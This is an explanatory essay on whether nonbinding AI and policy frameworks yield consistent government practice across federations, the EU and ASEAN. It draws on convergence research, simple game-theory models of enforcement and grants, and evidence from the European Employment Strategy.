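# Can nonbinding national AI frameworks produce consistent practice across states, provinces and member countries?

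## What is a nonbinding national framework, and what counts as consistent practice?

A nonbinding national framework is a shared set of principles or guidelines that governments within a country may follow but are not legally required to. Such frameworks are common in federations, where states, provinces or territories hold their own powers, and several now deal with artificial intelligence. In June 2024, Australia's federal, state and territory ministers agreed to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which covers their own agencies' use of AI. It promises a nationally consistent approach but leaves each jurisdiction to write its own policies. It is an open question whether governments that endorse the same principles then do the same things or only publish similar documents.

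### Why national governments ask instead of ordering

In a federation, the constitution divides powers between a central government and subnational governments, and neither level can change the other's status or role on its own. Fenna explains in *Benchmarking in federal systems* that this division takes different forms. In Australia, Canada and the United States, each level is supposed to make and administer its own policy within its own fields. In Germany, the central government makes much of the law and the states carry it out. The real arrangements are messier than either model, particularly in the first three countries, whose founders divided the powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their lists of powers don't mention AI, which is now used in schools, hospitals and welfare offices, all traditionally subnational responsibilities.

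A national government sometimes has no power to order states or provinces to act. The United States is the clearest case, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) describes the relevant rulings. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In 1997 it struck down a law that made state police run background checks on people applying for handgun licences, and in 2018 it struck down one that barred most states from authorising sports betting. Congress may still regulate private companies directly and override conflicting state law (preemption). It may also invite states to run a federal scheme, provided that federal officials do the work in any state that declines. Congress could therefore write safety rules for AI companies, but it could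 not order a state legislature to pass an AI statute or a state agency to carry out inspections.

A national government with the power to set binding rules may still choose not to, because it would have to pay for the people who enforce them and because state governments answer to their own voters and resent supervision. Another reason is the old argument that states serve as laboratories, each trying something different and copying what works, which is appealing for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Fenna doubts that this describes real federations very well, since governments experiment less than the theory needs and have limited means of learning from one another.

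Like a federation, the European Union can pass laws that bind its member countries in some fields. But its members are sovereign nations and it has no direct taxing power, so it cannot steer them with money as the US and Australian federal governments steer their states. Where member countries have kept the power to act, as in much of social policy, the EU has since 2000 used a procedure called the open method of coordination. According to *The Open Method of Coordination* (Prpic, 2014), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, governments agree on goals and indicators, apply the goals as they see fit, and then submit to nonbinding evaluations.

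The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is looser still. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) proposed a working group to advise member countries "who wish to adopt components of this Guide". The guide has no legal force, as the law firm Linklaters confirms in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*. *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Han-Wei Liu calls ASEAN's guides a voluntary floor beneath contrasting national approaches. ASEAN members can bind themselves when they want to. In November 2026 they signed the region's first legally binding pact on the digital economy, according to *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026). The pact took several years to negotiate, Singapore's deputy prime minister says in CNA's *ASEAN countries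 sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026), and this partly explains why guides are more popular than treaties.

### Three instruments

Governments that cannot or will not use legal obligation have tried persuasion, comparison and money. These are the tools of soft coordination.

In a peer review, governments examine and comment on one another's policies against shared guidelines. The usual definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that conducts dozens of reviews a year. Pagani's *Peer Review* describes a systematic assessment of one state by others, meant to help it improve its policies and comply with agreed standards. A review may work by showing officials how a neighbour solved the same problem, or by putting pressure on governments through embarrassment. Conzelmann's *Peer reviews* (2023)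 finds both in the OECD's practice and regards pressure as the more robust.

Benchmarking means measuring governments on common indicators and comparing the results, usually in public. Fenna notes that some people use the word for the comparison alone, while others reserve it for using the comparison to find and copy better methods. States can set up a scheme among themselves to learn from one another, or a central government can impose one and back it with financial rewards or the shame of a low ranking. The higher the stakes, the more officials are tempted to improve their scores while neglecting what the indicator is meant to represent.

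A conditional grant is money that a lower level of government receives from a higher one only if it meets stated terms. The mildest term is an earmark, which the OECD's *Classification of intergovernmental grants* defines as a condition that the recipient spend the money on a specific purpose. Stricter terms may require the recipient to pass a law, report data or reach a standard. Because a state can turn the money down, a grant can support a framework that remains nonbinding, but refusing is expensive. The political scientist Martha Derthick, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Conditional Grants*, thought that by the 1970s the national government had used grant conditions and partial preemption to make American state and local governments "agents of its purposes".

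### Four things that can be consistent

Suppose two states both endorse the principle that a public agency should assess the risks of an AI system before using it. Their texts match, and each state can truthfully report formal adoption. Their rules may still differ a good deal in design. One state might require a written assessment of every system and an outside reviewer's signature, while the other recommends a checklist for large projects. Practice is what officials do, such as how many assessments they complete, how often they change or drop a system as a result, and how they respond when an agency skips the step. Outcomes are the effects on people, such as how many benefit claimants an automated system wrongly turns away.

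Agreement at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at the next. A state with a weak rule and a diligent agency may assess more systems than one with a strict rule and no staff to carry it out. Two states with identical practices can still get different outcomes if they bought different software or serve different populations.

Political scientists who study convergence have mostly worked at the upper end of this scale. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) distinguish policy outputs, the programmes that governments adopt, from policy outcomes, the effects of those programmes. They study only outputs because, they argue, too many other factors influence outcomes, and they warn that adopting a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation". Practice lies between outputs and outcomes, so a researcher could measure both without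 examining practice.

*Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter by Holzinger and Knill, divides outputs further into having a policy at all, the instruments it uses, and the exact settings of those instruments, such as a limit value or a tax rate. They predict that governments will converge most on having a policy and least on its settings. Two countries have many possible settings to choose from and no particular reason to choose the same one, even though a setting is the easiest thing to change within one country.

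Data in Holzinger's *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (2006) fit the prediction. Her project compared 24 countries in pairs on 40 environmental policies between 1970 and 2000, and calculated how much of the remaining dissimilarity disappeared in each decade. In the 1990s the figure was about 51% for having a policy, 36% for instruments and 18% for settings. Policies that international law did not require converged less than obligatory ones, at 20% against 44% for having a policy and 7% against 18% for settings.

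The 40 policies were not a random sample, and Holzinger cautions against generalising from them. Even so, the drop in similarity is steep, and it occurs entirely within the written rules, since limit values are part of a rule and the data do not cover enforcement. If similarity falls this much between the existence of a rule and its details, there is little reason to assume that it recovers when inspectors apply the rule.

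Yet people often cite counts of adopted texts as if they were evidence of practice, probably mainly because texts are easier to collect. A researcher can download every AI policy in a federation in an afternoon, but finding out whether agencies follow those policies takes access to their files and staff, and often an auditor's legal powers. In older fields, official statistics partly fill the gap, and Holzinger remarks that outcome data, such as unemployment figures, are often easy to get. Government use of AI has no comparable measure.

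"Adopted", "implemented" and "aligned" can each mean that a government has published a document or that its officials now behave differently, which makes it easier to mistake the first for the second.

Policies can also spread without converging. The number of adopters typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off once almost everyone has joined. Even then, their policies may differ. Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, and Gilardi, in *Transnational diffusion*, call this spread diffusion, and both stress that it may or may not lead to convergence. A government can borrow a neighbour's policy and rewrite most of it, and a count of adopters would still include that government.

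### Measuring convergence

Knill defines policy convergence as any increase, over a given period, in the similarity of one or more features of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions. Consistency means that jurisdictions are similar at a given time, whether or not they have become more so. Governments that were alike from the start are consistent without having converged, and governments that have converged may still differ widely.

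Researchers commonly measure convergence as a fall in the spread of governments' scores, called sigma-convergence. The standard measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. To test whether lagging governments are catching up, called beta-convergence, researchers regress each government's gain on its starting score. A negative slope means that governments with lower starting scores gained more.

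In a hypothetical example, five states have adopted the same framework. Each state's practice score is the percentage of AI systems in use for which agencies have completed the required risk assessment.

| State | First score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The mean rises from 60 to 80, while the standard deviation halves from 28.3 to 14.1. The coefficient of variation accordingly falls from 0.47 (28.3 ÷ 60) to 0.18 (14.1 ÷ 80). The gains lie exactly on the line

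gain = 50 − 0.5 × first score,

so the slope is −0.5: for every ten points lower a state started, it gained five points more. By both measures the states have converged. A count of adoptions would have shown five out of five at both dates. It would have missed the difference between a state that assessed a fifth of its systems and a state that assessed all of them, and it would have missed the tripling of state A's score too.

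The coefficient fell partly because the mean rose. It would have dropped to 0.35 even if the standard deviation had stayed at 28.3, so the standard deviation is worth checking too.

The two measures can also give different results. If the five states had swapped places, with A rising from 20 to 100, E falling from 100 to 20 and the others trading likewise, the slope would be strongly negative but the spread would be unchanged. Catching up can also start too late, or go too slowly, to reverse an earlier increase in the spread. Mendez's *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* gives an example from 84 countries. Poorer countries began to catch up after 2000, but the variance of log income per head was still 1.76 in 2019, compared with 0.92 in 1960.

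When a comparison covers few governments, a single outlier can reverse the result, and federations tend to have few members. Holzinger shows this with limits on sulphur in gas oil. Across 17 countries, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.77 in 1990 to 0.98 in 2000, which looks like divergence. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18.

Measures of spread can also miss convergence when governments settle into separate groups, as they would if rich states converged on one level and poor states on another. Plümper and Schneider (2009) found this using artificial data that they had generated to contain convergence.

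Measured consistency also depends on how governments that have no rule yet are scored, which matters a great deal for a field as young as AI. When Holzinger treated two countries without a policy as dissimilar in her environmental data, overall similarity rose from 3% of the possible maximum in 1970 to 65% in 2000. When she treated them as similar, it fell from 82% to 74% over the same period, a slight divergence.

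Neither measure shows whether the practice is any good. If all five states in the example had ended at 20, the coefficient of variation would be zero, meaning perfect consistency, but four out of five systems would still have no assessment. Holzinger and Knill therefore track the direction of convergence as well as its degree. A shrinking spread is convergence at the top if the mean rises and convergence at the bottom if it falls. Changes in the mean can also mislead, because countries without a standard are left out of it. In Holzinger's data, the average limit for coliform bacteria in bathing water rose from 1,000 per 100 ml in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000, but only Finland and Sweden, the two countries that had a limit in 1970, had relaxed theirs. Another fifteen countries had adopted their first limit by 2000, and in nine of them it was 10,000.

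## Why would a government follow a framework it is free to ignore?

Governments often follow a nonbinding framework because it is useful to do what other governments do. When following it is burdensome, they usually need another reason, such as money, embarrassment or fear of a stricter law. Two games with invented payoffs show the difference. In both, two states choose at the same time and each cares only about its own payoff.

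### Matching forms and matching enforcement

Suppose two states must each choose a form for companies to report AI incidents. Forms A and B are equally good, but companies and investigators save effort if both states use the same one. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Other state uses form A | Other state uses form B |
|---|---|---|
| **Form A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
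| **Form B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use form A, neither wants to switch, because a state that switched alone would drop from 3 to 1. Their only difficulty is picking the same form first. If each tossed a coin, they would match half the time and average 2.

A nonbinding standard that recommends form A can solve this problem. If a state thinks the other will use form A with probability p, it expects 1 + 2p from choosing A and 3 − 2p from choosing B, so it prefers A whenever p is above one half. The standard therefore works if it leads each state to believe the other is more likely than not to follow it. But a state that has already built its systems around form B will switch only if switching costs less than the 2 it gains by matching the other state.

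Two states that use the same reporting form may still respond very differently to a company that never files a report. Suppose a state that enforces strictly loses some investment to its neighbour, but residents of both states are safer when both enforce strictly.

| | Other state is strict | Other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state gets 1 more by being lax, whatever the other state does (4 instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if it is lax). Because being lax is the dominant choice, both states end up lax with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a framework that only recommends strictness doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

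Real governments worry about losing business to their neighbours, though perhaps less than the table implies. Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. A city of 50,000 people had about 4% lower odds of adopting a law if a neighbour of the same size lacked one. The effect disappeared for cities of about 147,000.

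States also deal with each other repeatedly, which can rescue strict enforcement. Suppose each state stays strict as long as the other does and turns lax for good if the other cheats. Cheating then earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If δ is the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the current one, staying strict is worthwhile when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

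which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. That is a low bar. But each state must be able to see how strictly the other enforces its rules, and it must be willing to weaken protection for its own residents as a punishment.

### What a grant can buy

A central government can change the enforcement game by paying a grant, g, to any state that is strict. A strict state then earns 3 + g if the other state is strict and g if the other is lax, while a lax state still earns 4 or 1. If g is more than 1, being strict is the better choice whatever the other state does.

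This assumes the payer can see enforcement. If the payer sees only the statute, a state can pass a strict law, collect the money and enforce the law laxly. To keep the sums simple, we assume passing the law costs nothing.

| | Other state enforces strictly | Other state enforces laxly |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict law, strict enforcement** | 3 + g | g |
| **Strict law, lax enforcement** | 4 + g | 1 + g |
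| **No law** | 4 | 1 |

A state receives the grant in both of the top rows, so lax enforcement leaves it better off by 1 whatever the size of the grant. Even a small grant would get every state to pass the law, but a much larger one still wouldn't change practice.

Audits help because a lax state risks losing its grant. If the payer catches a lax state with probability q and takes back the grant g, a state does better by being strict when q × g is more than 1. If audits catch one lax state in four, the grant must be more than 4, so a payer that spends less on audits has to spend more on grants.

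A low-capacity state needs a larger grant because strictness costs it more. It may have to hire its first inspectors, buy technical advice and build a database that a richer state already has. If this adds k to the cost, the grant has to exceed 1 + k. With k = 2, the threshold is 3, or 12 if audits catch only one lax state in four. A grant of 2 with perfect monitoring would make the high-capacity state strict and leave the low-capacity state lax. Since both were lax before, the grant would make their practice less consistent. Paying the weaker state in advance for staff and equipment would work better, because it reduces k and doesn't depend on results the state cannot yet produce.

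Party politics can also discourage a government from adopting a policy, even when funding is available. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) describes how states responded when the federal government offered to fund an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government covered the full cost of newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards. States with more Republican voters still tended to hold out, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, the federal share was only 50% to 83%, yet nearly every state joined within four years, and a state's political leaning did not predict when it joined. A grant that persuades one state may therefore fail to persuade an equally capable state whose governing party dislikes the policy. Programmes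 such as Race to the Top, a US competition for school funding, provide a fuller test of how funding affects states' decisions.

### Learning, imitation, reputation and networks

A government may also follow a framework because it learns that the recommended policy works. For this to happen, some governments must try the policy first, there must be reliable evidence of the results, and officials elsewhere must have the time to study that evidence and the freedom to act on it.

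Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn as the share of a state's population that already lived under other cities' antismoking laws. For each additional percentage point, a city's odds of adopting one rose by 3.2% if it had 50,000 people and by 4.7% if it had 500,000. The measure is reasonable for antismoking laws, which cities rarely repealed and public health researchers later found to be effective. Few AI rules are old enough to have a comparable record, so governments copying one another's AI rules today mostly cannot be copying proven successes.

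Partisanship also interferes with learning. DellaVigna and Kim examined 602 US state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had already done so, which is consistent with states learning from their neighbours. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it. In a smaller group of policies for which economists had estimated effectiveness, party politics had become more important for effective and ineffective policies alike. These patterns don't prove causation, but they suggest that good evidence from a state run by one party may not persuade a state run by the other.

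Imitation requires much less than learning, because a government that wants to resemble a leading one can copy its policy without asking whether it worked. In Shipan and Volden's data, a city of 50,000 had 59% higher odds of adopting an antismoking law if the nearest bigger city had one. The figure was 34% for a city of 500,000 and fell to zero at about 1.2 million. The effect was also short-lived. It shrank by nearly half when they used the bigger city's policy from two years earlier. Learning and imitation are hard to separate, since a small city may copy its neighbour because the neighbour's law succeeded. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about small governments' capacity. If they imitate more and learn less, their laws may resemble a leader's without suiting their own residents or budgets.

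Reputation requires an audience that cares what a government has done and can find out. Dai, a political scientist who studies treaties, observes that theories of cooperation rely on international institutions to supply information about compliance but rarely specify how the institutions do this. Some, such as the body that monitors compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, send inspectors, while many others depend on what governments choose to report. If the audience for an AI framework can see only published policies, a state can earn a good reputation by publishing a policy, even if it doesn't follow it.

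Professional networks can put pressure on officials even when voters aren't watching. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), when the officials who attended its meetings had often drafted the rules themselves and found violations personally embarrassing. This works best if the same people stay in their jobs and have influence at home. *The Open Method of Coordination* (Kröger, 2009) reviews research on the European Union's system of nonbinding coordination and reports that officials often failed to pass what they had learned to their superiors, and that senior politicians were mostly absent.

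Networks also struggle when a decision creates losers. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarise a study of a forum for European energy regulators. Its members produced workable technical guidelines but were less successful at settling conflicts over who should bear the costs. In terms of the two games, experts may be able to agree on a form but have trouble getting their governments to pay for enforcement.

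### The shadow of hierarchy

Governments may cooperate voluntarily to avoid laws they would like less. Héritier and Lehmkuhl define the shadow of hierarchy partly as a threat by legislators to pass unwelcome laws unless those affected change their behaviour. The strength of the threat depends on how likely the legislators are to act.

In the enforcement game, suppose that a federal law would leave each state 5 units worse off, and that one state's laxity raises the chance of such a law by d. A state does better by being strict if 5 × d is more than the 1 unit it gains by being lax, so d has to be above 20 percentage points. This is plausible with two states. With fifty, one lax state hardly affects what the federal legislature does, so each is tempted to rely on the others to prevent the law. A threat against a whole group is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the central government can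 single out the states that fall short.

The government making the threat also has to be able to carry it out. The US Congress, for example, can threaten to override state AI laws but not to make states enforce federal ones. Legislators also have to agree among themselves. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe how the European paper and plastics industries began to regulate themselves under the threat of new or tougher laws. The European Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, which made the threat less credible. The Commission did little to monitor or punish either industry afterwards. Self-regulation was ineffective in plastics, while in paper market incentives compensated for the lack of oversight. These were companies, not governments, but the case suggests that a threat strong enough to get commitments may be too weak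 to make sure they are kept.

This is discouraging for a body such as ASEAN, which has no legislature to impose AI rules on its members. In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) accept that the prospects look bleak where institutions are too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules, but they argue that researchers have overlooked substitutes for the shadow of hierarchy.

### Unable or unwilling?

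A government that endorses a rule but doesn't carry it out may be unable to, or it may prefer not to. In the 1990s, scholars of international treaties argued about which explanation is more common. Treaties are legally binding, but usually no one can force countries to comply, so much of the argument also applies to nonbinding frameworks.

Chayes and Chayes assume that governments generally try to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this, but give several reasons to find it plausible. Officials don't have time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every rule, so they tend to follow existing rules. Governments also helped negotiate the agreement and presumably shaped it to suit their interests. Finally, they feel obliged to obey the law. Only this last reason is much weaker for a framework that isn't law.

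Chayes and Chayes argue that governments rarely violate agreements deliberately. Most noncompliance arises because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to comply, or large changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the data without technical help. Chayes and Chayes also note that a country may count as "in compliance" once it has passed the required laws and regulations, even though building an effective regulator takes money, technical judgement and skilled staff. The sensible response is to clarify the rules and help governments carry them out.

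In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that good compliance records can be misleading because governments tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. They imagine a school board member who cuts rehearsals, counts the mistakes at school concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. Most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbon emissions, for instance, came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

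In their model, deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and as they agree to larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each country responds to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues also give examples of violations that a lack of capacity doesn't explain well. Rich countries were often the main violators of international fishing agreements, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Governments broke GATT trade rules because domestic industries rewarded them for protection.

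Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit and sometimes thirty times. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Transparency clearly mattered, because an inspector can see a tank in port but would struggle to catch a discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case probably shows that transparency and penalties work better together than alone. It also suggests that an AI framework would be more effective if it required things an outsider can check, such as a completed assessment on file, than if it required agencies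 to act responsibly.

Chayes and Chayes answer the charge that treaties are shallow by arguing that some are meant to start that way. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons, and by 1990 the members had agreed to a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues respond that where cooperation on trade deepened, enforcement grew with it. Members authorised sanctions only once under GATT, but its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation automatically unless members unanimously object. Yet Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

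The two accounts are compatible in the enforcement game. Chayes and Chayes are mainly concerned with k, the extra burden that strictness places on a weak state, while Downs and colleagues are concerned with the 1 that any state gains by being lax. A weak state can face both. Technical assistance reduces k but doesn't remove the gain from being lax, so it should be enough only where governments already want to comply.

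### Can vagueness be an advantage?

Most nonbinding frameworks are also open-ended, and members of the European Union have argued for years over whether that helps. *Hard and Soft Law in the Construction of Social Europe* (Trubek and Trubek, 2005) compares the EU's ordinary laws, which set uniform rules that courts can enforce, with its guidelines, such as those in the European Employment Strategy. Supporters think the guidelines can work "despite—or even because of" their open-ended, nonbinding character.

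Kröger lists the main reasons. Guidelines can accommodate countries with different institutions, and governments can revise them as they learn. They are easier to negotiate than laws and can break a political deadlock. They may also prepare the ground for binding rules later. Chayes and Chayes note that precision can create loopholes and produce a text that only a few experts understand. If the people applying a rule are trustworthy, a broad standard may achieve its purpose better than detailed regulations. Broad standards are attractive for AI, where a precise definition could be out of date within a year.

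Opponents reply that guidelines produce uneven results, cannot ensure compliance and cannot stop governments from competing to lower their standards. Politicians can also use guidelines to avoid blame. Trubek and Trubek report that opponents also worry that soft rules may get in the way of the binding ones that will eventually be necessary. The Trubeks criticise both sides for relying on assumptions about which method is superior and citing little evidence. They favour continuing with soft law and experimenting with combinations of soft and hard law.

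If supporters are right that open-ended guidelines work because each government can adapt them, then governments will solve the same problem in different ways. Their results might improve and even become more alike without their practice becoming consistent. Vague wording also makes failure harder to detect, because a government that has changed nothing can plausibly claim it was already following the principle.

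### Five predictions

If these theories are right, the record of nonbinding frameworks should show the following.

1. Governments will converge on forms, definitions and reporting formats more readily than on inspections and penalties, even without money or threats. Equal convergence on both would count against the distinction between the two games.
2. Grants that depend on passing a law will produce matching laws. Practice will change much more where the payer checks practice and can take the money back.
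3. Uniform incentives will widen the gap in practice between high- and low-capacity governments, unless the weaker ones also get help in advance. Matching laws may hide this gap, since imitation is cheap.
4. Governments will take voluntary coordination more seriously when binding rules look likely, and lose interest when the threat recedes or the central government is divided.
5. If incapacity is the main cause of noncompliance, failures will cluster in poorer governments and shrink with technical assistance. If incentives are the main cause, well-funded governments will also neglect the provisions that cost them most.

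## Did common guidelines and peer review bring European countries closer together?

Common guidelines and peer review have spread ideas between European governments, but there is little evidence that they made employment and welfare policies more alike. They seem to have worked better in higher education, where countries benefit from having matching degrees. Most of the research concerns the European Union's open method of coordination.

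### How the method works

In employment policy, the method is a cycle with six steps.

1. National ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, agree on common guidelines and sometimes on numerical targets.
2. Each government writes a national programme that turns the guidelines into its own goals and reforms.
3. Governments report on their progress, using common indicators where these exist.
4. Other governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, review the reports.
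5. The Council sends each country recommendations about its weak points, based on drafts by the Commission.
6. Ministers revise the guidelines and the cycle starts again.

This cycle varies by field. In research policy, for example, a committee of national officials mostly exchanged good practices and reviewed individual countries, according to *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli, 2010), a review for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies.

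A government that ignores a guideline or recommendation faces no legal penalty. *The domestic implications of European soft law* (López-Santana, 2006) contrasts this with ordinary EU law, under which European institutions can start proceedings against a government and the European Court of Justice can rule against it.

The method grew out of the economic policy guidelines that accompanied the EU's plans for a common currency in the early 1990s. It took its familiar form in 1997, when governments launched the European Employment Strategy. EU leaders named the method at a summit in Lisbon in 2000 and set targets for 2010, such as having 70% of working-age people and 60% of working-age women in work. Governments soon applied the method to poverty and pensions too.

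A 2005 revision made the process less demanding. According to Toulemonde (2010), in *Una evaluación del Método Abierto de Coordinación*, it cut the guidelines from about 100 to 24 and relied less on indicators and rankings, so that governments would treat the reforms as their own. It also moved much of the discussion into talks between the Commission and individual governments, which left countries less room to review one another.

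### Why governments chose it

In the mid-1990s, many European countries had high unemployment and ageing populations, and they were preparing to share a currency. They accepted binding rules on money and budgets but not on jobs and welfare, and *Beyond the Community Method* (2004) sets out to explain why. Kröger points to the differences between national welfare systems, which made a common law impractical. Another obstacle was that EU laws on social security needed every government's agreement. *Against the odds* (Vanhercke, 2009), a study of pension reform, reports that none had yet passed under that rule.

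Borrás and Radaelli give a more general explanation. Governments that disagree about what to do can often agree on a procedure, which lets them keep talking. This made the method most attractive in fields where their policies were least likely to converge.

### What ten countries reported

In *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy*, Copeland and ter Haar (2011) give the broadest count of reforms. They read the programmes that ten countries submitted each year from 2005 to 2009. For every activity related to the guidelines, they recorded the type of instrument, such as a law or a code of conduct, and the size of the change.

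In 165 of the 1,051 entries found, a government merely agreed that a goal was important. Another 370 were preparatory steps, such as policy papers and working groups. The remaining 516 were reforms, of which 309 introduced or replaced a policy and 207 adjusted an existing one. About half of the reforms were laws or other binding acts.

Copeland and ter Haar call most of this compliance "shallow" because governments tended to act on what they already considered a priority. Latvia, which had a large problem with undeclared work, was the most active country under the guideline that covered it. More than a third of Britain's reforms concerned education and skills, and most of those came in 2009, apparently in response to the recession.

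A government can report few reforms without having neglected the guidelines. Germany reported only 22, compared with 99 in France, but it had overhauled its employment services shortly before the study began. A country that reformed before the study period scores low on this measure, even if its policies already match the guidelines.

Recommendations are a better test because they are supposed to push a government towards something it has neglected. The Council issued 126 recommendations to the ten countries between 2007 and 2009. Many repeated earlier ones, so they covered only 61 pairs of country and topic. The table counts a pair as answered if the country reported at least one reform on that topic.

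| Country | Topics with a recommendation | Topics answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Sweden | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Netherlands | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Slovenia | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| France | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Poland | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Italy | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Latvia | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Czech Republic | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Germany | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| **All ten** | **61** | **35** | **57%** |

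The overall rate of 57% is hard to interpret without knowing how often governments reform when nobody recommends it. Copeland and ter Haar's data provide a rough baseline. They cover 25 topics in ten countries, and 156 of the 250 combinations (62%) had at least one reform between 2005 and 2009. So countries were about as likely to reform in an area picked at random as in one with a recommendation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 62% covers five years instead of three and includes the topics with recommendations. The Council also aimed its recommendations at weak areas, where reform may have been harder. The 57% therefore doesn't show whether recommendations made a difference.

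The table also provides some evidence on whether governments fail to comply because they are unable or because they are unwilling. Slovenia and Poland did much better than Germany, which had the staff and money to respond. If a lack of staff or money were the main reason, the newer and generally poorer members should have done worst. Copeland and ter Haar found no consistent difference between old and new members and concluded that the strategy could not get unwilling governments to act.

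All these figures measure formal adoption, as governments described it. Copeland and ter Haar knew governments would want to look like "good students", so they counted promises of future reform as preparation at most. But they had no information on whether officials carried out the reforms. They also didn't measure how similar the ten countries' policies were, so France's 99 reforms could have moved it closer to Germany or further away.

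### Who writes the recommendations?

A government is more likely to follow a recommendation if it helped to write it. In late 2010, Copeland and ter Haar interviewed four EU officials about how the recommendations were written. Staff in the Commission's employment department drafted each country's recommendations. Colleagues then standardised the wording, avoided describing how serious a problem was, and evened out the number of recommendations per country. Each government could then argue over the text with the Commission in as many private meetings as it wanted. In practice, the Council approved all the recommendations together by consensus, which gave every government an informal veto.

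One official complained that the worst performers received only one or two more recommendations a year than the best. The totals are consistent with this complaint. Over three years, France and the Netherlands, which reported many reforms, received 11 and 10 recommendations, while Germany and Poland received 12 each. Governments sometimes welcomed a recommendation because it supported a reform they were already planning.

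This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified in treaties, where good compliance may only mean that governments agreed to easy terms. Copeland and ter Haar had intended to use the recommendations to reveal "deep" compliance, but similarly concluded that these were little more than an extension of what governments already wanted. The EU nevertheless gave country recommendations a central place in Europe 2020, its economic strategy for the following decade.

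### What changed inside governments

Counting reforms can miss subtler effects, such as a change in what officials see as a problem. In 2002 and 2003, López-Santana interviewed more than 60 policymakers, experts, trade unionists and employers' representatives in EU institutions, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. She chose the three countries because their labour market policies differed. Sweden's had inspired much of the employment strategy, Spain's had the least in common with it, and Belgium's were in between.

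Only eight interviewees thought the strategy had little or no effect. All the interviewees in Belgium and 70% of those in Sweden said it had led policymakers to reconsider their policies. Officials in all three countries had begun to describe the problem as low employment, particularly among women, older people and immigrants, rather than high unemployment. In Spain, the EU recommended a strategy for lifelong learning year after year until ministries took new measures. An official there said they already knew they needed one, but the European strategy had been very important in getting them to act.

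Interviewees mentioned peer pressure much less often. About a fifth of the Belgians, a quarter of the Swedes and one person in Spain brought it up. López-Santana thinks the strategy worked mainly by framing, meaning that it defined which problems deserved attention and which solutions were respectable. Conzelmann, by contrast, considered pressure the more robust mechanism in the OECD's reviews.

In Belgium, a federation that divides employment policy between several governments, 79% of interviewees said the strategy had improved coordination within the country, compared with 54% in Sweden and 48% in Spain. An outside framework may therefore help a federation's governments work together, even if it doesn't make the federation more like its neighbours.

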